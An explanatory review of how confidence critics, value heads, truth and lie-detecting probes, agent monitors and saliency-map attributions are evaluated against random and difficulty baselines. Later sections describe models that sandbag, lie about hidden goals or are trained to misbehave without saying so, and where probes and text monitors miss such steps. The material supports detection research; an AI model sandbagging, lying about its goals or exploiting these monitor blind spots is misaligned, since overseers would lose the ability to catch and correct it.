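A critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward, so an ideal critic outputs the true probability of success, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics and used the critic's output at the last token of each answer as a confidence score. On 100 very hard problems, the critic's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.786 for the stated confidence of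 a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic carried over less well to obscure factual questions, where its AUROC was 0.734. The model got only 3% of those questions right, and the critic's predictions were far too high.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues trained a value head to estimate, from the question alone, whether a model knows the answer. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on completing stories. Its estimate also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it gave the model an 18% chance of knowing the answer, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

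Kadavath and colleagues recognised that the head might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than what its own model knows. To check, they trained value heads on two models, A and B, that had learned from different text. On the 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's head gave an average probability of 0.463 and B's gave 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's head gave 0.477 and A's gave 0.408. Each head gave its own model's successes a higher average probability than the other head did, but only by about 6 percentage points.

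They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted B's successes slightly better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models scored 0.863 on A's successes. The heads therefore mostly learned which questions are hard for both models.

### Easy questions and better answers

Suppose a model answers an easy question 100 times and a hard question 100 times.

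| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90 | 10 |
| Hard question | 10 | 90 |

A score gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one, so it reports only which question the model was answering. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one:

- In 8,100 pairs, the correct answer is to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question, so the correct answer scores higher.
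- In 1,800 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so they tie.
- In 100 pairs, the wrong answer scores higher.

With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within each question, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The score is also perfectly calibrated. Its mean squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a score that always predicts the overall average of 0.5, so a critic can remove most of that error just by identifying the question.

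The choice of random baseline determines whether this score looks useful. The 100 highest-scoring answers are 90% correct, while a random draw from all 200 would be 50% correct. But all answers to the same question have the same score, so the score can't help someone pick the best answer to a particular question. Picking by score succeeds 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one, the same as picking at random. The baseline for selection must therefore draw at random from answers to the same question.

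*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula:

AUROC_overall = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18 and AUROC_between is 8,100/8,200, or about 0.99. If each question has only one answer, λ is zero, and the overall AUROC can't show whether a signal distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Researchers can then only test whether the signal adds anything to a baseline that knows the question.

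A difficulty baseline can mislead when there are several answers per question. A natural measure of difficulty is the success rate of the other attempts. If three of five answers are correct, each correct answer scores 2/4, because two of the other four are correct, and each wrong answer scores 3/4. Every wrong answer then outranks every correct one, so the baseline's AUROC within the question is 0, and beating it doesn't show that a signal can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Within a question, the signal should be compared with 0.5, the AUROC expected from random scores.

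Very few correct–wrong pairs usually come from the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% came from different questions. A token-level confidence score called the logit gap had an overall AUROC of 0.799. It ranked the correct answer higher in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Ranking was less accurate for same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score.

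A partial remedy is to compare only questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) grouped questions by how many of three other models had solved them. Within these groups, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74, and the paper's own confidence score reached 0.79. Both scores reflect more than this rough measure of difficulty. But the measure has only four levels, so questions in the same group can still differ a good deal in difficulty.

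A signal that can tell correct from wrong answers to the same question may still be detecting something other than correctness. Kirin's early probe could do this for logic puzzles, while output probabilities combined with features of the question scored the correct answer higher only 52% of the time. But in 237 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one usually took longer to reach its conclusion. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, compared with 52% of the other 52 pairs. The probe may therefore be detecting how soon the model will commit to an answer.

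### Choosing among several answers

In best-of-N selection, a model produces N answers and a score determines which one is used. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a very well-calibrated probe can be mediocre at selecting answers. They trained a linear probe on trivia, using the activations between a model's reasoning and its final answer. On held-out trivia, the average gap between the probe's confidence and Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 17.8 for the model's stated confidence.

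Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Both fell far short of the best possible choice. The probe's AUROC within questions was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for a second model, Ministral-3-8B. The within-question AUROC was 0.07–0.24 below the overall AUROC on every dataset. The probe should still beat a random choice, but majority voting does too, and it doesn't require access to activations.

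Xi and colleagues also trained models to state the probe's score as their confidence. On new datasets, the calibration error was 0.113 when the models were trained on each answer's own probe score, and 0.099 when they were trained on the average score for each question. Differences between answers to the same question therefore seem to have contributed little to calibration.

A well-calibrated score can be useful for selecting answers. Wu and colleagues report that confidence trained with their method selected answers to hard mathematics problems better than majority voting did, although they explain that even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for selection.

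Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, compared using a probe to select paragraphs with choosing them at random. They estimated the value at each paragraph break by letting the model finish the solution several times from there. Then they trained the probe to predict from activations how much each paragraph had changed the value. In the selection test, the model wrote four possible next paragraphs and they kept the one with the highest predicted change, repeating this until the model reached an answer.

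| Method | Average accuracy on MATH500, three models |
|---|---|
| One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 61.3% |
| Majority voting | 65.0% |
| Random choice among four paragraphs | 66.1% |
| Choice by the model's own true-or-false judgement | 67.3% |
| Choice by the probe | 72.3% |

The probe's lead over random choice was 6.2 points on average and 2.3, 7.9 and 8.3 points for the individual models. Its lead over the single answer was 11 points, but random choice accounts for nearly half of that. Xu and colleagues used the best layer for the probe, so the result may be somewhat too favourable if they chose that layer by its performance on the test problems.

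### A robot's value head

Training a value head on a robot model's own attempts made it very good at predicting success, but it did not learn to choose between actions. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (October 2026), Gao, Cao and colleagues studied Cosmos Policy, a model that proposes a short sequence of robot movements, generates images of what should happen next, and predicts the value of the result. When its value head had learned only from demonstrations, it predicted success on simulated kitchen tasks with an AUROC of 0.53. Training on 1,200 of the model's own attempts raised this to 0.87–0.90. But when the model proposed several sequences from the same position, the value head's ranking of them was essentially unrelated to their outcomes, with rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.05.

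We can learn little about the value head from this result alone, because the proposed movements were almost identical. After 16 steps, the robot's hand typically ended up within a few millimetres of the same place. Earlier researchers had nevertheless found large gains from choosing well when they ran each of 16 proposals once and counted the best result. With the same method, Gao and colleagues also found that success rose from 46.1% to 58.3%.

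With this method, a lucky proposal can look like a good one. If 16 identical proposals each have a 50% chance of success, at least one will almost always succeed. Gao and colleagues therefore ran each proposal several times from the same simulated state, chose the best one using three runs and scored it on a separate run. The gain over an average proposal fell from 10.2 points to 0.9. Three runs are too few to identify the best proposal reliably, so this underestimates the possible gain. In a different set of tasks with 17 runs per proposal, between 24% and 52% of the apparent gain was real.

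To test the value head more fairly, the researchers made the proposals differ more by shifting the planned movement about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres in various directions. The value head still failed, with an average rank correlation with the outcomes of 0.01 over 11 test conditions, while a linear probe on the activations for the imagined future reached 0.19. To get the probe's null distribution, they shuffled outcomes only among proposals from the same position and retrained the probe after each shuffle. On a task that involved turning on a stove, the probe's correlations for the two larger shifts were 0.31 (p = 0.001) and 0.37 (p = 0.0005).

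Some of this information was still present in the activations that produce the value, where a probe had a correlation of 0.11, so it disappeared only in the value head's final step. Gao and colleagues attribute this loss to how the value head is trained. As in the example with two questions, differences between situations account for most of the prediction error, so training does little to teach the value head the differences between actions.

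On a test set of such choices, the best proposal beat the original movement by 11 percentage points. Choosing by the value head and choosing at random both lowered success by 8–10 points, because most shifted movements were worse than the original.

A selector trained to compare alternative movements did better. It first predicted whether the original movement would fail, and only then looked for a replacement. This raised success by 2.0 points per decision, whereas a random replacement in the same situations lowered it by 1.9. Over whole attempts at tasks it had not trained on, success rose from 62.6% to 69.8%. However, in cross-validation, a selector given only the current situation and the direction of the shift gained 1.9 points per decision, compared with 2.5 for the full selector, so much of the benefit didn't depend on the imagined future.

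### Value neurons and question length

Xu and colleagues also looked for value information in activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. They trained a small network to predict success from these activations, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The remaining inputs, which they call "value neurons", were less than 1% of the activations but predicted success about as well as the full set.

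Across four models and two sets of questions, one on mathematics and one on science, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations. Value neurons beat length in six of the eight comparisons, one of them by only 0.72 to 0.71. Length scored higher in the other two, both on the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by 0.77 to 0.71 in mathematics and 0.65 to 0.63 in science.

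The value neurons' scores also came from whichever number of neurons worked best, an advantage that question length did not have. Their average lead of 0.05 is therefore modest evidence that they contain information beyond question length.

### Values in the middle of an answer

A critic outputs a value at every token, but Wu and colleagues found that changes in this value don't reliably show where a solution goes wrong. Their critic's value fell when the model found a contradiction, started guessing or used up much of its token limit, but not at the earlier mistake that had caused the contradiction. Similarly, it rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had led to it.

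Wu and colleagues explain that the critic learns to predict the final result, not whether each step is correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mistake that makes a correct final answer less likely should also lower an ideal critic's prediction. The critic seems to respond to signs of trouble in the text. The evidence is preliminary and mostly examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

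Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a similar signal in a model without a critic. They wrote 300 artificial conversations in which Qwen3-8B appears to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. For the first paragraph written after the model had discovered the rule, they averaged the activations before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule, then subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average. They call the resulting direction in activation space the value axis.

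On rules not used to build it, the axis separated tokens before that point from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95. But the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked only position could also score well. Tests on other material are more informative. On competition mathematics, the axis predicted whether the model would call its own answer correct, with an AUROC above 0.75, which is evidence about the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

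Jiang and colleagues also compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions of the same code. On average, correct code scored higher on the axis than code with each type of damage. The difference was largest, at 1.05 standard deviations, when they shuffled the lines. It was smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors, which leave the code looking much the same.

Shuffling the code, unlike shuffling the scores, tests whether the signal responds to damage, not how well it would do by chance. Scrambled code is also improbable text, so the model's output probabilities would be a natural baseline. Another test suggests that the axis does not track correctness alone. Replacing variable names with single letters makes code harder to read but need not change what it does, yet it produced a difference of 0.69 standard deviations, more than logical bugs did.

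The axis also responds to what a model has learned to prefer. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. The share of tests in which that word had the highest value on the list rose from 21% to 36.2%. In ordinary sentences, the value of the preferred word rose about 25 times as much as that of control words. This is good evidence that training changed the signal for that word specifically, but it also means a high value can reflect past rewards rather than a good chance of success.

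### A critic as a training reward

Researchers can also use an internal signal as part of the reward during training. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, for a system that answers questions from supplied documents. Their critic predicts the risk H that an answer is false from the size of the outputs of selected attention heads. It learned from true and false answers in TruthfulQA, where it had an AUROC of 0.759 on held-out pairs. The reward was

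R = R_task − 0.08 × H,

where R_task measures word overlap with a reference answer.

Jia and colleagues added a shuffled-reward control to test whether the critic's scores are informative. In each training batch, they calculated the real risk scores but randomly reassigned them among the answers. A comparison with training without the critic would not be enough, because any varying penalty might change how training proceeds.

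| Training of Qwen3-8B, tested on RAGTruth | Recall | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 43.82 | 35.96 | 44.42 |
| Shuffled scores | 38.20 | 37.50 | 46.21 |
| Real scores | 48.08 | 38.18 | 47.89 |

The real scores beat the shuffled ones on all three measures. The lead was almost 10 points for recall, the share of relevant evidence that appears in the answer, but much smaller for exact matches and F1, a measure of word overlap. On those two measures, even shuffled scores did better than no critic, producing about two-thirds of the real scores' gain in exact matches and half their gain in F1. Part of the real scores' gain on these measures therefore either did not depend on which answers the critic scored as risky or was random variation between training runs.

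In principle, a penalty that depends only on the question should not push training towards one answer over another. The advantage of the real scores therefore suggests that the critic can distinguish between answers, not just recognise hard questions. A more direct test would be to generate several answers to each question and shuffle the scores only within each question.

The full system also gave fewer answers with unsupported claims, 21.2% compared with 32.0% for the strongest competing system. But the results for the shuffled control cover only recall, exact matches and F1, so they can't show how much of that difference came from the critic's scores.

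## Probes for truth and deception

Developers can train a critic because they can grade the answers it scores. Labels for a lie detector are harder to get because a false answer isn't always a lie. A lie contradicts something the model represents as true, but a model that repeats a popular misconception may have learned the misconception. Some researchers therefore tried to find truth in the activations without using labels.

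### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method of this kind is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
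2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations from one layer.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, divide by their standard deviation, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes much of the difference that comes only from the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability p₊ and the "No" text a probability p₋. Training minimises (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)², summed over all the questions.
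5. Average p₊ and 1 − p₋. If the result is above 0.5, the probe's answer is "yes".

The first term in step 4 is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This loss is the same for a probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong. The evaluation therefore reverses all of a probe's answers if its accuracy is below 50%. With that rule, CCS reached 84.8% accuracy on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, but only 62.1% on GPT-J, an ordinary language model.

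### Random probes and many good directions

Reversing a probe's answers whenever it scores below 50% raises the average score of a useless probe. On 400 independent questions, coin tosses would average about 52% instead of 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested CCS probes with their random starting weights. On some easy datasets, these untrained probes averaged 75%. Reversal explains little of that gain over 50%, so right and wrong answers must be far enough apart in activation space for many directions to separate them.

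CCS did better than the random probes. One of its developers replied to Roger that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% would cut the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. But comparing CCS with a 50% baseline had exaggerated how much of its accuracy came from the search.

Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. By contrast, removing the difference between the average activations for true and false statements lowered accuracy to about 50%.

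These results are consistent with each other if each of the 20 directions has a small cosine similarity with that difference. The squared cosine similarities between one direction and 20 mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so all 20 cosine similarities could be about 0.22, but they could not all be higher. A probe can therefore be accurate while capturing only a small part of the information about truth, and its accuracy does not show that it has found the only truth direction.

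A low loss is even weaker evidence that a probe tracks truth. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was 50–57%.

### Other features that fit the objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS objective does not single out truth. For any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions an animal, a probe can output p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero.

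The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this in practice by asking Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, whether film reviews were positive, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each review. CCS and two standard clustering methods all fell to 50% accuracy. The clustering methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

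A more natural distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations still visibly separated positive from negative reviews, but less strongly than they separated the two opinions Alice could give.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made predictions similar to those of principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without a consistency rule. CCS's performance therefore seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs. Beating a random probe shows that a method has found a prominent direction that happens to match the labels on that dataset, and a different prompt can make another direction more prominent.

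### Prompts with random labels

Newer methods generate their own labels to draw out a model's knowledge. One of them, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that fit together and then uses them to prompt or train the model. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of the benefit simpler methods could produce. The simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt, labelled "true" or "false" at random.

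Random labels recovered 53–93% of the accuracy gap between prompts without examples and prompts with many correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four randomly labelled examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 10 points, to about 61%. Sixteen correctly labelled examples raised it to about 68%, so the random labels recovered roughly 60% of that gain. On Alpaca, a set of responses to instructions, one randomly labelled example did almost as well as several correct ones. But on the Gender dataset, random labels did worse than no examples.

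Random labels contain no information about which answers are true, but examples with random labels can still help by showing the model the task and the answer format. A prompt without examples lacks both this help and correct labels, so beating it doesn't show that a method has generated informative labels. A prompt with randomly labeled examples is a better baseline because it lacks only informative labels.

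Shrivastava and colleagues also found a simple method that nearly matched training with correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K. They took the model's own predictions, changed those that contradicted each other, and trained the model on the result. On TruthfulQA, this kind of correction can leak the answers because the consistency rule specifies which responses to a question share a label. One obviously false response can therefore reveal the labels of the others.

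The datasets were also easy because they had roughly equal numbers of true and false answers and no feature more prominent than truth. Farquhar and colleagues' examples did have a more prominent feature. The simple methods also gained little or nothing from more data, whereas training on over ten times as many correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

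Probes trained with labels can still learn features other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on statements labelled true or false, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes scored below 50%. Results were still poor when they added some negated statements to the training data, so the probes had probably learned something that only coincided with truth in the original data.

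The most obvious feature a probe could detect instead of deception is text that reveals the label. A model told to underperform on a test has that instruction in its prompt, and it may also discuss the plan in its written reasoning. A probe can score well by detecting either, but a text monitor could read both directly.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether probes rely on text that reveals the behaviour they are meant to detect. It covered three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the experimenters filtered out the revealing tokens, such as system prompts and written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely apply this kind of filtering when they evaluate monitors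 that read a model's output.

The experimenters also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is about chance, compared with 0.89. Training may have changed the activations in other ways, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference. Still, a high score in an unfiltered test is poor evidence that a probe can detect behaviour that the text doesn't reveal.

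Single words can have an even larger effect. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious requests fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after the experimenters removed highly predictive words. Chance is 0.5, so the activations still distinguished the two groups, but the probes now ranked most malicious requests below harmless ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test responded overwhelmingly to the format of the prompt.

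### Lies in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. Half were false answers in character, and half were correct answers from the same model as an ordinary assistant.

A surface baseline can score perfectly on this form of the test, because the system prompt shows which answers are false. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt and tested the probes again. In a separate test of compliance, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, so a probe that tracked obedience instead of truth would rate the wrong answer as more truthful.

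| AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B, by what the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
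| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five rows show earlier designs. All of them looked good with the original prompts, but two fell below 0.5 when both answers followed the same prompt. All five failed the compliance test, including the two that had held up best.

The new probe is also linear, but its training data included questions where the system prompt required a wrong answer, so obeying the prompt was no longer the same as telling the truth. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because none of them were in its training data. Other confounders probably remain, since the "Did you lie?" probe passed the compliance test and two similar tests on Gemma 4 31B but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

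These results depend on von Klinski and colleagues' definition of a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model asserts as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail this test even though it detected something real. But the character's sincerity makes little difference to a user who receives a false answer.

### Different kinds of deception

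Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how well a single probe detects deception across ten datasets. They trained each probe on factual statements that followed either an honest or a dishonest instruction, and varied the wording of the instructions. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard wording gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single wording, which they picked using held-out examples, raised this to 0.721.

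Picking the best wording separately for each dataset gave a score of 0.797. But Natarajan and colleagues used the test scores to choose among 23 wordings, including seven intended as controls, so this figure is partly luck. Some of the gains are probably too large to be luck. On one dataset of lies under pressure, the standard wording scored 0.374 and an instruction about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

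Probes trained on activations from part of a dataset and tested on the rest clearly separated honest from deceptive responses in each dataset, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The probes may rely on features peculiar to a dataset, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence that they would detect new kinds of deception.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even larger difference in probe performance between kinds of lies. A linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.76–0.84, depending on the layer, when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself. When the model falsely denied having certain knowledge, the AUROC was 0.13–0.14. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.86–0.87, but knowing to reverse them would require labelled examples of that kind of lie.

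### Probes against text monitors

The strongest positive result comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), which trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. The best designs combine activations from six layers and many tokens. After each step an AI agent takes, the researchers add a question about its conduct and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

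They compared these probes with language models that read a record of the agent's actions and rated how suspicious each step was. The table shows results on one of their two benchmarks. At its chosen threshold, each detector flags at most 1% of acceptable steps.

| Agent | Detector | Bad steps flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Probe | 73% | 0.980 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35% | 0.976 |
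| | Qwen3.5-397B itself | 42% | 0.957 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Probe | 66% | 0.972 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 0.967 |
| | Nemotron-3 Ultra itself | 0% | 0.866 |
| Kimi K3 | Probe | 92% | 0.991 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48% | 0.967 |
| | Kimi K3 itself | 76% | 0.978 |

On one benchmark, the probe flagged more bad steps than every text monitor on all three agents. On the other, one text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged 65.1% of bad steps for Kimi K3, against 64.5% for the best probe. Kimi K3 also monitored Qwen, and the probe beat it by 25–28 points across the two benchmarks.

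The text monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or its reasoning, both of which can affect the activations. The probes therefore beat monitors that read only the actions, but this doesn't show that the probes had information missing from the full text. The system prompt alone can't explain the result, because many of the acceptable steps came from earlier in the same runs and so had the same prompt. Probes also take less compute, because they use activations that the agent has already computed.

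Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested statements whose truth no monitor could judge from the text alone. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. Probes separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models had different weights, so the activations could also differ for reasons unrelated to lying.

A second test avoided this by comparing each model's denials of its real goal with its denials of goals it did not have. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, and 0.63 for the worst. So the probes detected something the text did not reveal, but on this test they had no clear advantage over a much simpler signal, the difference between the model's output probabilities for admitting and denying a lie when asked. The median AUROC was 0.913 for that signal and 0.908 for the probes.

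### Why the false-alarm rate matters

On Qwen, the probe and Claude Haiku had almost the same AUROC, 0.980 and 0.976, but the probe flagged more than twice as many bad steps. This is possible because AUROC averages the share of bad cases caught across all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of that range, so a monitor that caught nothing there would lose at most 0.01 in AUROC.

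A monitor that stops an agent or alerts a person has to work in that low false-alarm range, because most alarms are false when bad steps are rare. If one step in 1,000 is bad, then at the rates in the table, about one alarm in 15 would be real with the probe and one in 30 with Haiku. Reviewers would probably need an even lower false-alarm rate, and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate doesn't show which detector would do better at that lower rate.

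Some monitors can't operate at a low false-positive rate. GPT-6.1 Sol had an AUROC of 0.924–0.957 on the benchmark in the table, but it flagged nothing at the 1% limit because between 4.6% and 11.9% of acceptable steps had the highest possible score. Some of these scores came from the monitor itself, and others were assigned because its provider blocked the request. Any threshold that flagged anything would have flagged all of these steps. A score with finer distinctions at the top would be more useful, even if its AUROC were no higher.

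The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of harmless cases. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set its 1% false-alarm limit on neutral conversations, which may be easier to recognise as honest than the borderline cases in real use. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they used for testing. Qwen had about 27,700 acceptable steps, of which roughly 277 lay above the threshold, so a few unusual steps would hardly move it. But a different mix of tasks could produce a much higher false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

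*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception. The researchers set thresholds on one collection of data, tested them on different kinds of data, and gave false alarms the most weight. In their combined system, clearly high or low probe scores settle a case, and uncertain cases go to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

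## Attribution scores

Attribution scores estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. Researchers rarely know the true contributions, so they usually can't check the scores directly, as they can check a lie detector on statements they know to be lies. Instead, they compare the scores with something random, such as a network with random weights or a random choice of inputs. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, where the scores form a heat map called a saliency map.

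### How the scores work

Suppose a model takes three inputs and computes

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ × x₂² + x₃.

For the input (3, 2, 1), the output is 13. Four common methods score the inputs as follows:

- **Gradient.** The score is the slope of the output, meaning how fast it changes as one input changes slightly. For x₁ the slope is x₂², or 4.
- **Perturbation.** The researcher replaces one input with a reference value, here 0, and records how far the output falls. Without x₁ the output is 1, a fall of 12. For patches of an image, this is known as occlusion.
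- **Shapley values.** All inputs start at 0, and the researcher restores them one at a time. The score is the average amount that an input adds over all six possible orders. Restoring x₁ adds 12 if x₂ is already back and nothing otherwise, so its score is 6. SHAP is a popular family of methods for estimating these values.
- **Integrated gradients.** The inputs move in a straight line from 0 to their real values. The score is the average slope along the way, multiplied by the distance the input moved. For x₁ that is 4/3 × 3 = 4.

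| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| Perturbation | 12 | 12 | 1 | 25 |
| Shapley values | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. Only Shapley values and integrated gradients divide up the full difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for (0, 0, 0).

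Papers usually call (0, 0, 0) the "baseline", but it is a reference input that stands for missing information, not a random comparison. If the reference were (0, 0, 1) instead, x₃ would score zero by every method in the table except the gradient, which doesn't use a reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the average of the data, training examples and blurred images among the common reference inputs. It also cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

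### Randomising the network

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network has learned something else. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into two tests:

- **Random weights.** Compute the map for a trained network. Then replace its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recompute the map after each step.
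- **Random labels.** Train a second network of the same design on the same images with permuted labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Compare its maps with those of the properly trained network.

The weights test uses an untrained network as the baseline. Unlike the label shuffles for probes, the labels test retrains the whole network, not just a small classifier on top.

Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues first reported that random weights didn't change these maps at all, but an erratum in the code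 repository *sanity checks saliency* withdraws that statement.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible even after the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of the network. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they used absolute values, but with the signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remains because the method multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and the reference, so a black pixel with a black reference scores zero whatever the weights are.

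### Does the test judge the method or the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that even a perfect method could produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network should respond mostly to the digit, and a random one may too.

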